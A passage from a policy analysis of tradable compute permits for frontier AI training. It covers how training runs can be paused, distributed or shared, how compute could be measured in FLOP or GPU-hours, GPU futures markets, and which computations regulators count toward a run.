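Developers routinely save checkpoints during a run, which are copies of everything needed to continue it: the parameters, the training algorithm's running averages, the position in the dataset, and the point reached in the training schedule. AdamW, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each parameter, so a checkpoint of a 500-billion-parameter model trained with it holds about 1.5 trillion numbers. In 32-bit format that is 6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. The developer can switch off its chips, load the checkpoint a year later and continue, using extra FLOP only to repeat any steps taken since the last save.

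The training schedule needs more care. The learning rate determines how far each step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it during the run. If training stops while the rate is still high, the parameters have not settled. To continue after the schedule has ended, the developer has to raise the rate again, which can disturb what the model has already learned.

Lidin and colleagues dealt with both problems while training Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Fewer participants supplied chips than the team had expected, so it held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run and then resumed lowering it. Near the end, the team raised the rate again for a short phase on better data. A quarter of that data was ordinary web text, included to keep the model from losing what it had learned. The model's scores rose on the harder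 tests and fell slightly on some of the easier ones. This phase used little more than 1% of the training data, so it is weak evidence about doubling a run after a year's pause.

A training run can also use an amount of compute that varies over time. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a two-billion-parameter model with the same total FLOP. They started with four groups of chips and added up to 12 more for parts of the run. The average score on text tests stayed between 60.6% and 61.3%, and the run with the most extra chips finished in 62% of the usual time.

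B could therefore start its five-unit run before knowing whether it will get all the permits. Suppose it builds a model of the right size for five units but has to stop after 2.5. If B lowers the learning rate before stopping, the corrected scaling law gives a reducible loss of 0.0537, less than 1% above the 0.0533 for a model designed for 2.5 units. B would also have a model to sell in the meantime.

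Delay hurts B far more. With 2.5 units a year, its run takes two years, and algorithms improve in the meantime. If they double the value of compute every nine months, the rate cited earlier, 2.5 units spent on a new run in the second year are equivalent to 6.3 units in the first. That is more than the five units in B's two-year run, so B would do better to abandon its half-trained model and start again. A resumed run can use better data and reinforcement learning, which narrows the gap, but it can't easily adopt a new architecture. In this simple comparison, starting again is better whenever algorithms double the value of compute in less than a year.

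### Spread the run over several sites

Large runs divide the work among many chips, usually by data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes part of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, which shows how each parameter should change to reduce the loss. The groups average their gradients, make the same update and start on the next batch. Each group has to send about one number per parameter at every step, so distant sites need extremely fast connections between them.

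Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates what such connections would cost. Its plan links 23 data centres in the eastern United States with 4,800 km of fibre. They would draw 10 gigawatts and complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 500 units, in about 100 days. The sites would process a batch in about five seconds and exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

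Nobody has built a network on this scale. But Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested the method across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power. A network adds points of failure and engineering work, and its owner has to deal with regulators in several states.

Low-communication training can use much slower connections. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. It works like this:

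1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own part of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, often 30 and sometimes several hundred.
3. Each site calculates the difference between its new parameters and the ones it started with.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They use the average to update a shared model, and add momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.
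6. Every site replaces its copy with the shared model and begins the next round.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compares DiLoCo with data parallelism at a range of model sizes. The table shows how much higher or lower the total loss was with DiLoCo when the copies synchronised every 30 steps.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
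|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Using more copies raises the loss, and so does synchronising them less often, but both effects tend to be smaller in larger models. In return, the sites need far less bandwidth. In a simulation of a model with 405 billion parameters, data parallelism needed 126.5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time, while DiLoCo needed 2 when the copies synchronised every 100 steps.

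A developer has to train for longer to make up for a higher loss, and that takes more permits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the same results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. B would then need 7.5 units to match a five-unit run on a single site. The penalty is smaller for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. By the researchers' own curve, about 25% more compute would offset its 1.1% higher loss, so B would need about 6.3 units. The penalty might vanish for much larger models, but nobody can be sure, because the largest model in the study used about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and B's run is some 40,000 times larger.

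Ordinary DiLoCo also has to wait for its slowest site. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the newer version by Douillard and colleagues, removes this delay. A central computer collects updates from the sites that are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and continues without the others. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or more than one failure a minute overall. When split into eight separate groups, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% under a conventional system that could also keep running after failures. Models with five billion parameters scored almost the same on text tests either way, 69.8% and 69.7%.

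The method has also worked between distant sites. The blog post *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The connections ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can supply.

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining, because most of the chips only generate attempts at problems and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect, used more than 800 nodes (separate computers or clusters). The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

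None of these methods reduces the number of permits that B needs, even if each of its eight sites performs only 0.625 units.

### Share the run with other developers

Splitting a run does help with a shortage of permits if the other sites belong to developers with their own permits. B and C could pool their equal shares for one five-unit run. All four developers could pool theirs for a ten-unit run. Under the corrected scaling law, that model's reducible loss would be 22% lower than a 2.5-unit model's. But the developers would have to share the resulting model, and competitors may not want to sell the same one. A ceiling of five units per run would also forbid the ten-unit run.

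*Covenant-72B* describes a large training run split among at least 70 participants, each with eight or more Nvidia B200 chips, over ordinary internet connections. They used a relative of DiLoCo that compresses each update more than 146-fold. In each round they trained for 20 minutes and exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The model scored slightly higher than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, at 67.1%, but lower on HellaSwag, at 80.6% compared with 84.3%. The comparison is loose because the two models were trained on different data, and LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as much.

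The project was open to anyone, so it needed spare participants. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the system used updates from only 16.9. If every submission took a full round of work, about 31% of the computation went into updates that were not used. The participants would then have needed permits for 44% more compute than went into training the model. A consortium of four established companies could probably manage with fewer spares.

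Participants can also divide the model. In *Agora* (2026), each participant works on a single stage of the model. A central authority assigns the stages, because the stage with the least computing power limits the speed of the whole run. No participant has to hold the complete model, which might suit competitors who don't trust one another.

Training runs shared over the internet are still small. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, roughly a thousandth of B's planned run. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in such projects has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, but does not expect them to catch up with frontier runs this decade. The main obstacle is collecting enough chips, and large developers already have them.

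### Why two runs of five units don't make one of ten

Developers who train separately can't simply add their runs together. Two independent five-unit runs start from random parameters and use most of their compute to learn the same grammar, facts and programming languages. A ten-unit run learns these once and uses the rest of its compute to learn harder things. According to the corrected scaling law, the best ten-unit model has about 1.4 times as many parameters as the best five-unit model, trains on 1.4 times as many tokens and ends with a reducible loss about 12% lower. Averaging the predictions of two five-unit models usually helps a little, but it doubles the compute needed for each answer.

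Model merging averages the parameters of two models, which works only if each parameter does a similar job in both. Two runs with different random starts can store the same knowledge in different places, so the averaged model usually performs far worse than either. Models that branched from the same checkpoint are much easier to merge. DiLoCo repeatedly branches copies from a shared checkpoint and merges them, and Charles and colleagues found that the loss rises as the gap between merges grows, up to the 300 steps they tested. Merging two independent runs at the end would be like using DiLoCo without a common start and with a gap as long as the whole run, which was more than 110,000 steps for Covenant-72B.

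Sharing the first part of a training run can be very useful when permits are scarce. The four developers could jointly train a base model with three units, and then each use 1.75 units to train its own copy. That uses exactly 10 units and gives each developer a model trained with 4.75 units, nearly twice its equal share and still under the ceiling of five. All four models would start with the same general knowledge, and the developers would compete on what they add to it.

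They could later combine their specialised copies as experts in a single model. A small part of the network, called a router, would learn to send each token to the most suitable expert. But a copy may lose general abilities as it specialises. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the models often got worse at other tasks. The combined model is also larger and needs some further training before its router works well. There is little public evidence that this approach can replace a single large pretraining run at the frontier.

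In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This takes little compute once the teacher exists. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters can generate a trillion tokens for about 10^24 FLOP, or a hundredth of a unit, and training a 50-billion-parameter student on those tokens takes less than a third as much. But someone has to do the large training run first, and the teacher's owner has to agree to share its outputs.

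The student may also learn unevenly. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model improved on some knowledge and planning tasks but got worse at many others. The Gemma model got worse on every test outside mathematics. They attribute the difference to how well teacher and student match. A student can also learn from two five-unit teachers, but it can't learn from them anything that only a ten-unit run would have produced.

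### A verdict on each kind of indivisibility

Developers can divide a training run by pausing and resuming it or by distributing it among sites and owners. Some methods of distributing a run reduce the communication needed between sites, but developers have published little about how well these work at frontier scale. There is no reason for a permit system to require that a run take place on one site or within one year. But dividing a run helps a developer that is short of permits only if other developers contribute theirs or the developer can wait for its next allocation.

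Some training runs are economically indivisible, but the evidence doesn't support treating every smaller model as worthless. D would lose a sixth of its compute, which would raise its reducible loss by 3%. That probably wouldn't wipe out $4.5bn of value unless D's customers buy only the best model on the market. A's reducible loss would rise by 17%, so A has a better case that its run is indivisible.

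Whether whole runs should get priority also depends on how much value a smaller model keeps. Under the ceiling of five units, the best pair of whole runs is worth about 52% as much as all four full-size plans together. If every developer kept more than that share of its plan's value when it cut its run to 2.5 units, four small runs would be worth more than those two large ones, and the equal split would do well even without trade. If they kept less, the regulator should want fewer developers to hold the permits. To estimate that share, it can ask developers for their scaling curves and the prices of the smaller models they already sell, though they have a motive to exaggerate how much they need.

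The engineering does not require a legislature to make training runs legally indivisible. A law with small permits can accommodate paused runs, joint runs and shared base models, as long as it states who surrenders the permits and how to count a model trained from someone else's checkpoint.

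## Find where compute already comes in small units

Besides its five-unit run, B uses its chips to run experiments and serve customers, and it can do a little less of either. Developers can also rent chips by the hour. Whether any of this helps a developer that is short of permits depends on which computation the permits have to cover.

### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of released models cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute spending and about 7% of the total. The other $4.5 billion of R&D spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

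The totals come from press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so spending for the last quarter is a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Without that adjustment, final runs would be about 12% of R&D spending.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of final runs model by model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of around $390 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the total. The ranges are wide, but even at twice the estimate, final runs would be only a fifth of R&D spending.

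Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, although both companies spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did.

These are shares of spending, but permits would count FLOP. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more during research, when jobs fail or wait for one another. Suppose final runs reach 40% of the chips' peak speed and other research reaches 20%. Final runs that take 10% of the spending would then use 18% of the FLOP, and other research would use 4.5 FLOP for each FLOP in a final run.

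No comparable split for 2026 seems to be public. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In May 2026, Epoch AI also concluded that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

### What a developer can cut a little at a time

A developer that plans 1,000 experiments at 0.01 units each can save a whole unit by dropping the 100 least promising. It would lose less than a tenth of the experiments' total value. A few larger experiments, such as the trial runs that test a design before the final run, are harder to trim.

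Reinforcement learning can be divided even more finely. Its smallest piece is the rollout, a single attempt at a problem. A rollout of 10,000 tokens from a model with 500 billion active parameters takes about 10^16 FLOP, one ten-billionth of a unit. To use less compute, the developer can have the model make 12 attempts at each problem instead of 16, or stop training earlier. Fewer attempts make the results noisier, and stopping earlier means the model improves less, but both losses are gradual.

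Inference runs one request at a time, so a developer that has to save compute can limit free accounts, shorten answers or send easy questions to a smaller model. The developer still needs enough hardware to hold the model in memory. A model with 500 billion parameters in 16-bit format takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. But those chips can handle any number of requests up to their capacity, and the FLOP used rise and fall with the number of requests.

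A regulator could use this flexibility by making permits cover all R&D compute. In the example, the four final runs total 18 units. If each of those units comes with 4.5 units of other research, the developers' full plans total 99 units. Cutting that total in the same proportion as before gives a cap of 55 units, or 13.75 per developer. The table shows the result if each developer carries out its final run in full, takes the whole cut from its other research, and faces no ceiling of five units per run.

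| Developer | Final run (units) | Other research planned | Left for other research | Cut in other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 27 | 7.75 | 71% |
| B | 5 | 22.5 | 8.75 | 61% |
| C | 4 | 18 | 9.75 | 46% |
| D | 3 | 13.5 | 10.75 | 20% |
| Total | 18 | 81 | 37 | 54% |

All four final runs now fit without any trade, whereas at most two could go ahead under the narrow cap. But a regulator that worries mainly about large runs has made matters worse, because the year's final runs now total 18 units instead of at most 10. The developers have cut the compute that was easiest to give up and kept the compute that the cap was meant to limit. The ceiling would still stop A's run, but none of the others.

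### The large run makes the rest valuable

A final run takes a small share of spending, but B can't make up for a cancelled one by doing more of its other work. Much of that work depends on the model the run produces. Much of the experimental budget goes to choosing the design of the next large model, and many of the results have no use without it. Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to start from. Customers pay for inference because the model is good, and they may leave if a competitor trains a better one.

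Training a good model also depends on experiments, so a developer that cuts them by 71%, as A does in the table, may train a six-unit model with a worse design. The higher-precision layer that Khatri and colleagues tested is the kind of improvement developers find by experiment.

OpenAI's record suggests that the link between the largest run and the rest is looser than this argument implies, at least for a year or two. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The company had evidently found ways to improve its models without a larger final run. Epoch AI thought this would be temporary and expected the next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A developer with too few permits for one year's largest run could probably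 get by for a while on its existing models and better post-training.

### Chips, servers, racks and clusters

The basic unit of rental is the GPU-hour. Many cloud companies rent single chips, but the standard machine for training is a server with eight, joined by connections much faster than those between servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 extends the fast connections to 72 chips in one rack, so a customer who needs all 72 to work closely together has reason to rent the whole rack.

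Larger customers reserve clusters, because the provider has to buy chips that will lose value quickly and wants a commitment in return. Terms vary widely. Amazon's Capacity Blocks let a customer reserve servers for 1 to 182 days, while big private contracts commonly run for a year or more.

The table compares these units with B's planned run. It uses 40% utilisation throughout and a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for each chip in the rack.

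| Unit of rental | FLOP | Number needed for five units |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 for an hour | 1.4 × 10^18 | 347 million |
| Eight-H100 server for a day | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.8 million |
| 72-chip GB200 rack for a month | 1.9 × 10^23 | about 2,600 |
| 10,000 H100s for a year | 1.3 × 10^26 | about 4 |

Only the last of these is large compared with a developer's share of the cap. Even in that case, the customer doesn't have to spend a year's worth of FLOP on training, because it can sublet part of the cluster or use it for inference.

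### Why training runs use round numbers of chips

The number of chips in a large run is usually a product of whole numbers, because developers divide the work in several ways at once. Meta published the layout it used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that it released in 2024:

8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 H100s

The eight chips in each server split the calculations inside every layer of the model (tensor parallelism). Sixteen servers each held a different block of layers and passed their results along (pipeline parallelism). One complete copy of the model therefore took 8 × 16 = 128 chips. Meta used data parallelism across 128 copies.

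Meta couldn't have made good use of one extra chip. Adding another copy of the model would have taken 128 more chips, and the data still wouldn't have divided evenly. Each batch held 2,048 sequences of text, which gave 16 to each of the 128 copies, but 2,048 isn't divisible by 129. With half as many chips, Meta used 64 copies and gave each 32 sequences. For very long documents, it also split each text among 16 groups of chips and reduced the number of copies to eight, which kept the total at 16,384 chips (8 × 16 × 16 × 8).

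This layout fixes how many chips a developer can use at a time, but permits don't need to come in blocks, because a developer can hold them for any number of FLOP. The whole run took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 0.38 units, which is about 67 days' work at the speed Meta reported. Removing one copy and its 128 chips would have added about half a day and left the FLOP almost unchanged.

### Futures on the price of a GPU-hour

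Exchanges are trying to make the GPU-hour a standard financial product. In May 2026 CME Group (2026), which operates several American futures exchanges, announced compute futures with Silicon Data, a company that publishes rental prices for AI chips. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes separate contracts for the H100 and the newer B200, each covering 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. Traders could buy contracts for any of the next 36 months.

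The contracts settle in cash, so nobody delivers any chips. Suppose B expects to rent 100,000 H100s for a month next year. It buys 100,000 contracts at $2 per GPU-hour, and the price rises to $2.50. B's rent goes up from $146 million to $182.5 million, and the futures pay it the difference of $36.5 million. B still has to find 100,000 chips to rent, and if its own rent rises faster than the index, the futures cover only part of the increase.

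One such contract is worth about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. A regulator could easily issue permits of the same size.

CME planned to open trading on 5 October 2026, but Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reported that it postponed this because it lacked regulatory approval. The official review now runs until 8 January 2027, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), a company announcement. The announcement also reports that trading began on 3 December 2026 at PM MTF, a venue regulated in Cyprus under European Union rules. Only professional members can trade there, and it is too early to tell how much they will trade.

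Several other exchanges want to enter the market. ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans contracts on an index from the company Ornn and has announced a second set that adjusts for the cost of energy. Architect plans "perpetual" futures, which have no expiry date (Architect, 2026). In November, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* that Architect and another exchange, Nodal, were still seeking approval.

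| Venue | Index publisher | Price it tracks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | On-demand rental by the hour | Under review |
| ICE | Ornn | Spot prices from completed trades | Awaiting approval |
| ICE | NATIVX | Rental adjusted for energy | Awaiting approval |
| Architect | Ornn | Daily rental prices | Awaiting approval |
| Nodal | Compute Desk | One year of reserved capacity | Awaiting approval |
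| PM MTF | Compute Desk | One year of reserved capacity | Trading since 3 December |

The indices differ because GPU-hours are not uniform. Even on identical chips, an hour that the customer can cancel, an hour that the provider can take back and an hour in a year-long contract have different prices. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), doubts that compute is ready for a futures market. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that most of the money is spent through private deals and that dominant companies may be able to influence prices. It also questions whether compute is interchangeable and standardised enough yet, and whether buyers and sellers can find each other readily enough. The CFTC received more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI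 economy expands* (2026).

Permits avoid part of this problem because the law can make them identical, whatever chip the holder uses and wherever the chip is, provided that the regulator can measure the FLOP. But identical permits don't guarantee a liquid market. Thousands of companies rent AI chips, and the CFTC still isn't sure that the market is deep enough. The permit market in the example has four participants, and making the permits smaller would not increase that number.

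### Research credits that work on many machines

Academic computing has a common unit for different kinds of machines. In the ACCESS programme, which the US National Science Foundation launched in 2022, researchers apply for credits and exchange them for time on supercomputers at universities and research centres. Each machine has its own exchange rate. At invented rates of one credit for an hour on a processor core on one machine and 70 credits for a GPU-hour on another, a researcher could exchange 7,000 credits for 7,000 core-hours or 100 GPU-hours. Researchers can also convert unused time back into credits and try a different machine.

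A small project can receive up to 400,000 credits after a light review, and higher tiers go up to 1.5 million and 3 million. Projects that need more apply instead for time on particular machines, and a panel judges the whole proposal. The programme thus uses divisible credits only for small and medium projects. General credits would be of little use to a very large project if no single machine had room for it.

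ACCESS is good evidence that an administrator can set exchange rates between different kinds of hardware and that users can work with them. It is weak evidence about trade, because researchers get their credits for free and exchange them with the programme rather than with each other. There is therefore no price at which one laboratory drops its project so that another can run its own.

### Renting compute doesn't transfer the right to train

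Renting out chips provides a service that the customer uses up, while selling a permit transfers a legal right. Under a cap, B needs both chips and permits. With only 2.5 units of permits, it can't lawfully finish a five-unit run however many chips it rents, and it can't start one without chips even if it holds all five units of permits.

Competitors already trade compute. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, although its own AI division competes with both. But competitors might not be willing to sell each other permits. A company that rents out a data centre can build another, whereas nobody can create more permits under a fixed cap. A developer that sold its permits would give up its own training run and help a rival train a larger model.

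Permit prices would also behave differently from chip rents. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting enough H100s for one unit costs about $139 million. The four developers in the example would pay between $1.5 billion and $2.2 billion for a one-unit permit, more than ten times as much. A tighter cap would tend to raise permit prices and lower chip rents, because developers could do less training. Compute futures would then be a poor hedge against a permit shortage, and could even lose money just when permits became expensive.

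Unlike chip time, permits can also be stored. An hour of chip time that goes unused is lost, so its owner has good reason to sell it cheaply. A permit keeps its value until the regulator's deadline, and longer if the law allows banking, so a holder can wait for a better offer or keep the permit away from a competitor.

The rental market shows that neither hardware nor billing prevents small permits, but it is much less help with B's indivisible demand. A cloud customer who can't find enough chips this month can usually wait, use slower ones or run a smaller job. These options sometimes fail, so some economists have proposed auctions of GPU time in which customers bid for a complete package. B has fewer alternatives under a cap on final runs, and if permits are sold in tiny units, it could spend a lot on them and still not have enough for its run.

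## Choose the unit, count each run and round the remainder

B's five-unit run comes to almost seven units if the regulator counts every operation the chips perform. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results on the way forward through the model and recalculate them on the way back. A run that recalculates everything takes eight operations per parameter per token instead of six and produces the same model. B can't tell how many permits it needs until the law defines what a permit measures and which computations count.

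### FLOP, GPU-hours or installed chips

Permits measured in FLOP come closest to what the regulator wants to limit. The regulator can estimate a run's FLOP from the model or the hardware, as explained earlier. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's research centre, discusses both methods and the need to standardise them, partly because FLOP are hard to count for complex architectures.

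Current law allows large errors. The EU accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). For C's four-unit run, that is 1.2 units either way, or $2.4bn at a permit price of $2bn per unit. The EU's carbon market normally requires the largest plants to measure their main fuels to within 1.5%.

A permit law could do much better than 30% by prescribing the formula. The formula should probably leave out recalculated results, which add nothing to the model's training, but count training steps that the developer later discards. Otherwise a developer could call part of its run a failure and owe no permits for it.

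GPU-hours are easier to check, because they appear on cloud bills and in the software that assigns jobs to chips. Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures that would draw on such records. Companies would publish these disclosures every two weeks, for example, with the ratios used to convert between chip types. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's work into confirming that the visible compute went where the company claims and making sure that no other compute is hidden. Permits in FLOP need both checks too, since a developer can leave a whole run out of its records.

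Developers keep getting more computation out of each GPU-hour, which makes GPU-hours a poor unit for the cap. At 40% utilisation, the example's cap of 10 units equals 694 million H100-hours. If the developers raised utilisation to 50%, they would get 12.5 units from the same hours. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, according to the technical reference *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit at 40% utilisation would give them up to 20 units.

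Inspectors can count installed chips, but outsiders have only rough totals. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI had to work from financial reports and analysts' estimates because chip companies often don't publish their sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two separate methods to estimate China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but expressed confidence only to within an order of magnitude, because it couldn't determine how many chips had been smuggled in or how much compute Chinese companies rented abroad. A regulator with sales records and a right of inspection would get a more accurate count, though it still wouldn't know what the chips were computing.

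| | FLOP | Weighted GPU-hours | Installed H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator measures | Operations used in training | Chip time, adjusted for chip type | Chips in the holder's possession |
| Main evidence | Model design, token counts, training logs | Job logs and cloud bills | Sales records and inspections |
| Chips twice as fast | No change | No change if the weights are up to date | No change if the weights are up to date |
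| Utilisation rises from 40% to 50% | No change | 25% more training | 25% more training |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers on an H100 | Same number of operations | Up to twice as many operations | Up to twice as many operations |
| Better algorithms | A more capable model | A more capable model | A more capable model |

FLOP are the best unit for the permits, and GPU-hours are the best way to check them. C's four-unit run should take about 278 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If the logs show 417 million, the regulator can investigate whether C's chips averaged only 27% utilisation or C also trained something else that used two units.

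Permits measured in FLOP can discourage training at low precision. If every operation uses the same number of permits, switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't save any, and a developer may prefer 16-bit numbers, which train a slightly better model more slowly. A regulator could count an 8-bit operation as, say, 0.8 of a 16-bit one if tests showed that it contributed 80% as much to training. The discount shouldn't be larger than the tests support, or developers would switch to low precision just to use fewer permits.

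No unit deals with better algorithms. The regulator has to do that by issuing fewer permits, as it would with a falling ceiling.

### How many H100s a chip is worth

To convert GPU-hours, the regulator needs a weight for each type of chip. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI use peak speed in 8-bit operations:

weight = chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed

The table uses 16-bit speeds from *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, because the older A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode.

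| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 192 | 1.32 |

One research job in Larsen and Dean's sample log takes 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200. Each of those chips has a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives it a weight of 2.5, so the job counts as about 240,000 H100-hours.

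The H200 gets the same weight as the H100 although it has much more memory, which matters a great deal for some work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's total peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks on its own, grew 4.6-fold. A Russian news report on the research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that the inference measure takes account of memory, connections between chips and support for low precision. One Nvidia GB300 is worth eight H200s by that measure, but about 2.5 by peak 8-bit speed.

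This gap would matter for reinforcement learning, where a model generates long attempts at problems. Suppose a job takes eight million hours on H200s or one million on GB300s. With weights based on peak speed, the developer would need permits for eight million H100-hours if it used H200s and 2.5 million if it used GB300s. Changing chips would cut the permits it needs by 69% without any reduction in training. Giving the GB300 a weight of eight would close that gap but overcount pretraining, which depends more on raw speed. That weight might also be wrong for inference, because a GB300 running the Kimi K3 model reached only about half the throughput that Epoch AI's method predicts.

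Larsen and Dean call their unit a "quality-adjusted" GPU-hour. Approximate adjustments are good enough for an audit that publishes percentages, but in a market, any error in the weights lets permit holders get more compute per permit by using underweighted chips. If the regulator did use weighted GPU-hours, it should fix the weights before the year starts. Raising the GB300's weight from 2.5 to 4 halfway through would cut the number of GB300 hours covered by a holder's remaining permits by 38%.

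### What belongs to a run

Having chosen a unit, the regulator has to decide which computations to add up. Pretraining always counts. Existing rules treat the rest differently.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), anything the original developer does to a model after the large pretraining run, before or after release, belongs to the same model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The AI Act's compute count also includes the generation of synthetic data.

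Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This is a presumption rather than a strict rule, and the Commission judges case by case whether a change is significant, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Companies that don't know the original figure and can't estimate it use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*).

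Suppose C modifies B's finished five-unit model. If C knows how much compute B used, it can add 1.6 units, or 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, before the presumption applies. If C doesn't know, the limit is 0.033 units, about a fiftieth as much, which is a sensible way to encourage C to find out. The one-third rule decides who has to write the documentation. It would be a very bad way to decide who needs permits, because C could do 1.6 units of training without permits, more than half as much as D's planned run.

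California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. The wording seems to include the original run even if another company carried it out. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data.

Like the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a draft treaty published alongside If Anyone Builds It, a book from the same institute, sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, a tenth of the limit for a full run. Read literally, the draft limits each post-training run but not their sum, so ten in a row could add as much compute as the original run. Developers would have to report any post-training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, which would give the treaty's agency a chance to notice the compute adding up.

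The widest rule would count all the compute behind a model, including its base model, the models that generated its training data, the models that generated theirs, and so on, back to a cutoff date before machine-written text was common on the web. A developer could avoid this tracing by starting from random parameters and using only data it can prove is older than the cutoff.

| Rule | Later training | Synthetic data | Another company's base model |
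|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Counts towards the same model | Counts | New provider above one-third |
| SB 53 | Counts | Not mentioned | Seems to count |
| *If Anyone Builds It* draft | Separate limit for each run | Not mentioned in the training article | Separate limit for each run |
| Whole history | Counts | Counts, with the models that produced it | Counts |

Whole-history counting would make it almost impossible to train on recent web pages, since many contain text from large models that the developer didn't choose and can't identify. It would also add a teacher model's compute to its student's, so a student that takes 0.003 units to train on the answers of a five-unit teacher would count as more than five units and exceed the ceiling.

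But if the regulator doesn't count the teacher's training, a developer could train a five-unit model, use it to write and select better training data, and train a second five-unit model on the result. The second model would probably be better than the first, partly because of compute that doesn't count toward the ceiling. The regulator could reasonably count a teacher's training when a developer deliberately uses its outputs on a large scale, and ignore machine-written text that turns up in ordinary web data. It would still have to set a boundary between the two, and developers would argue about it.

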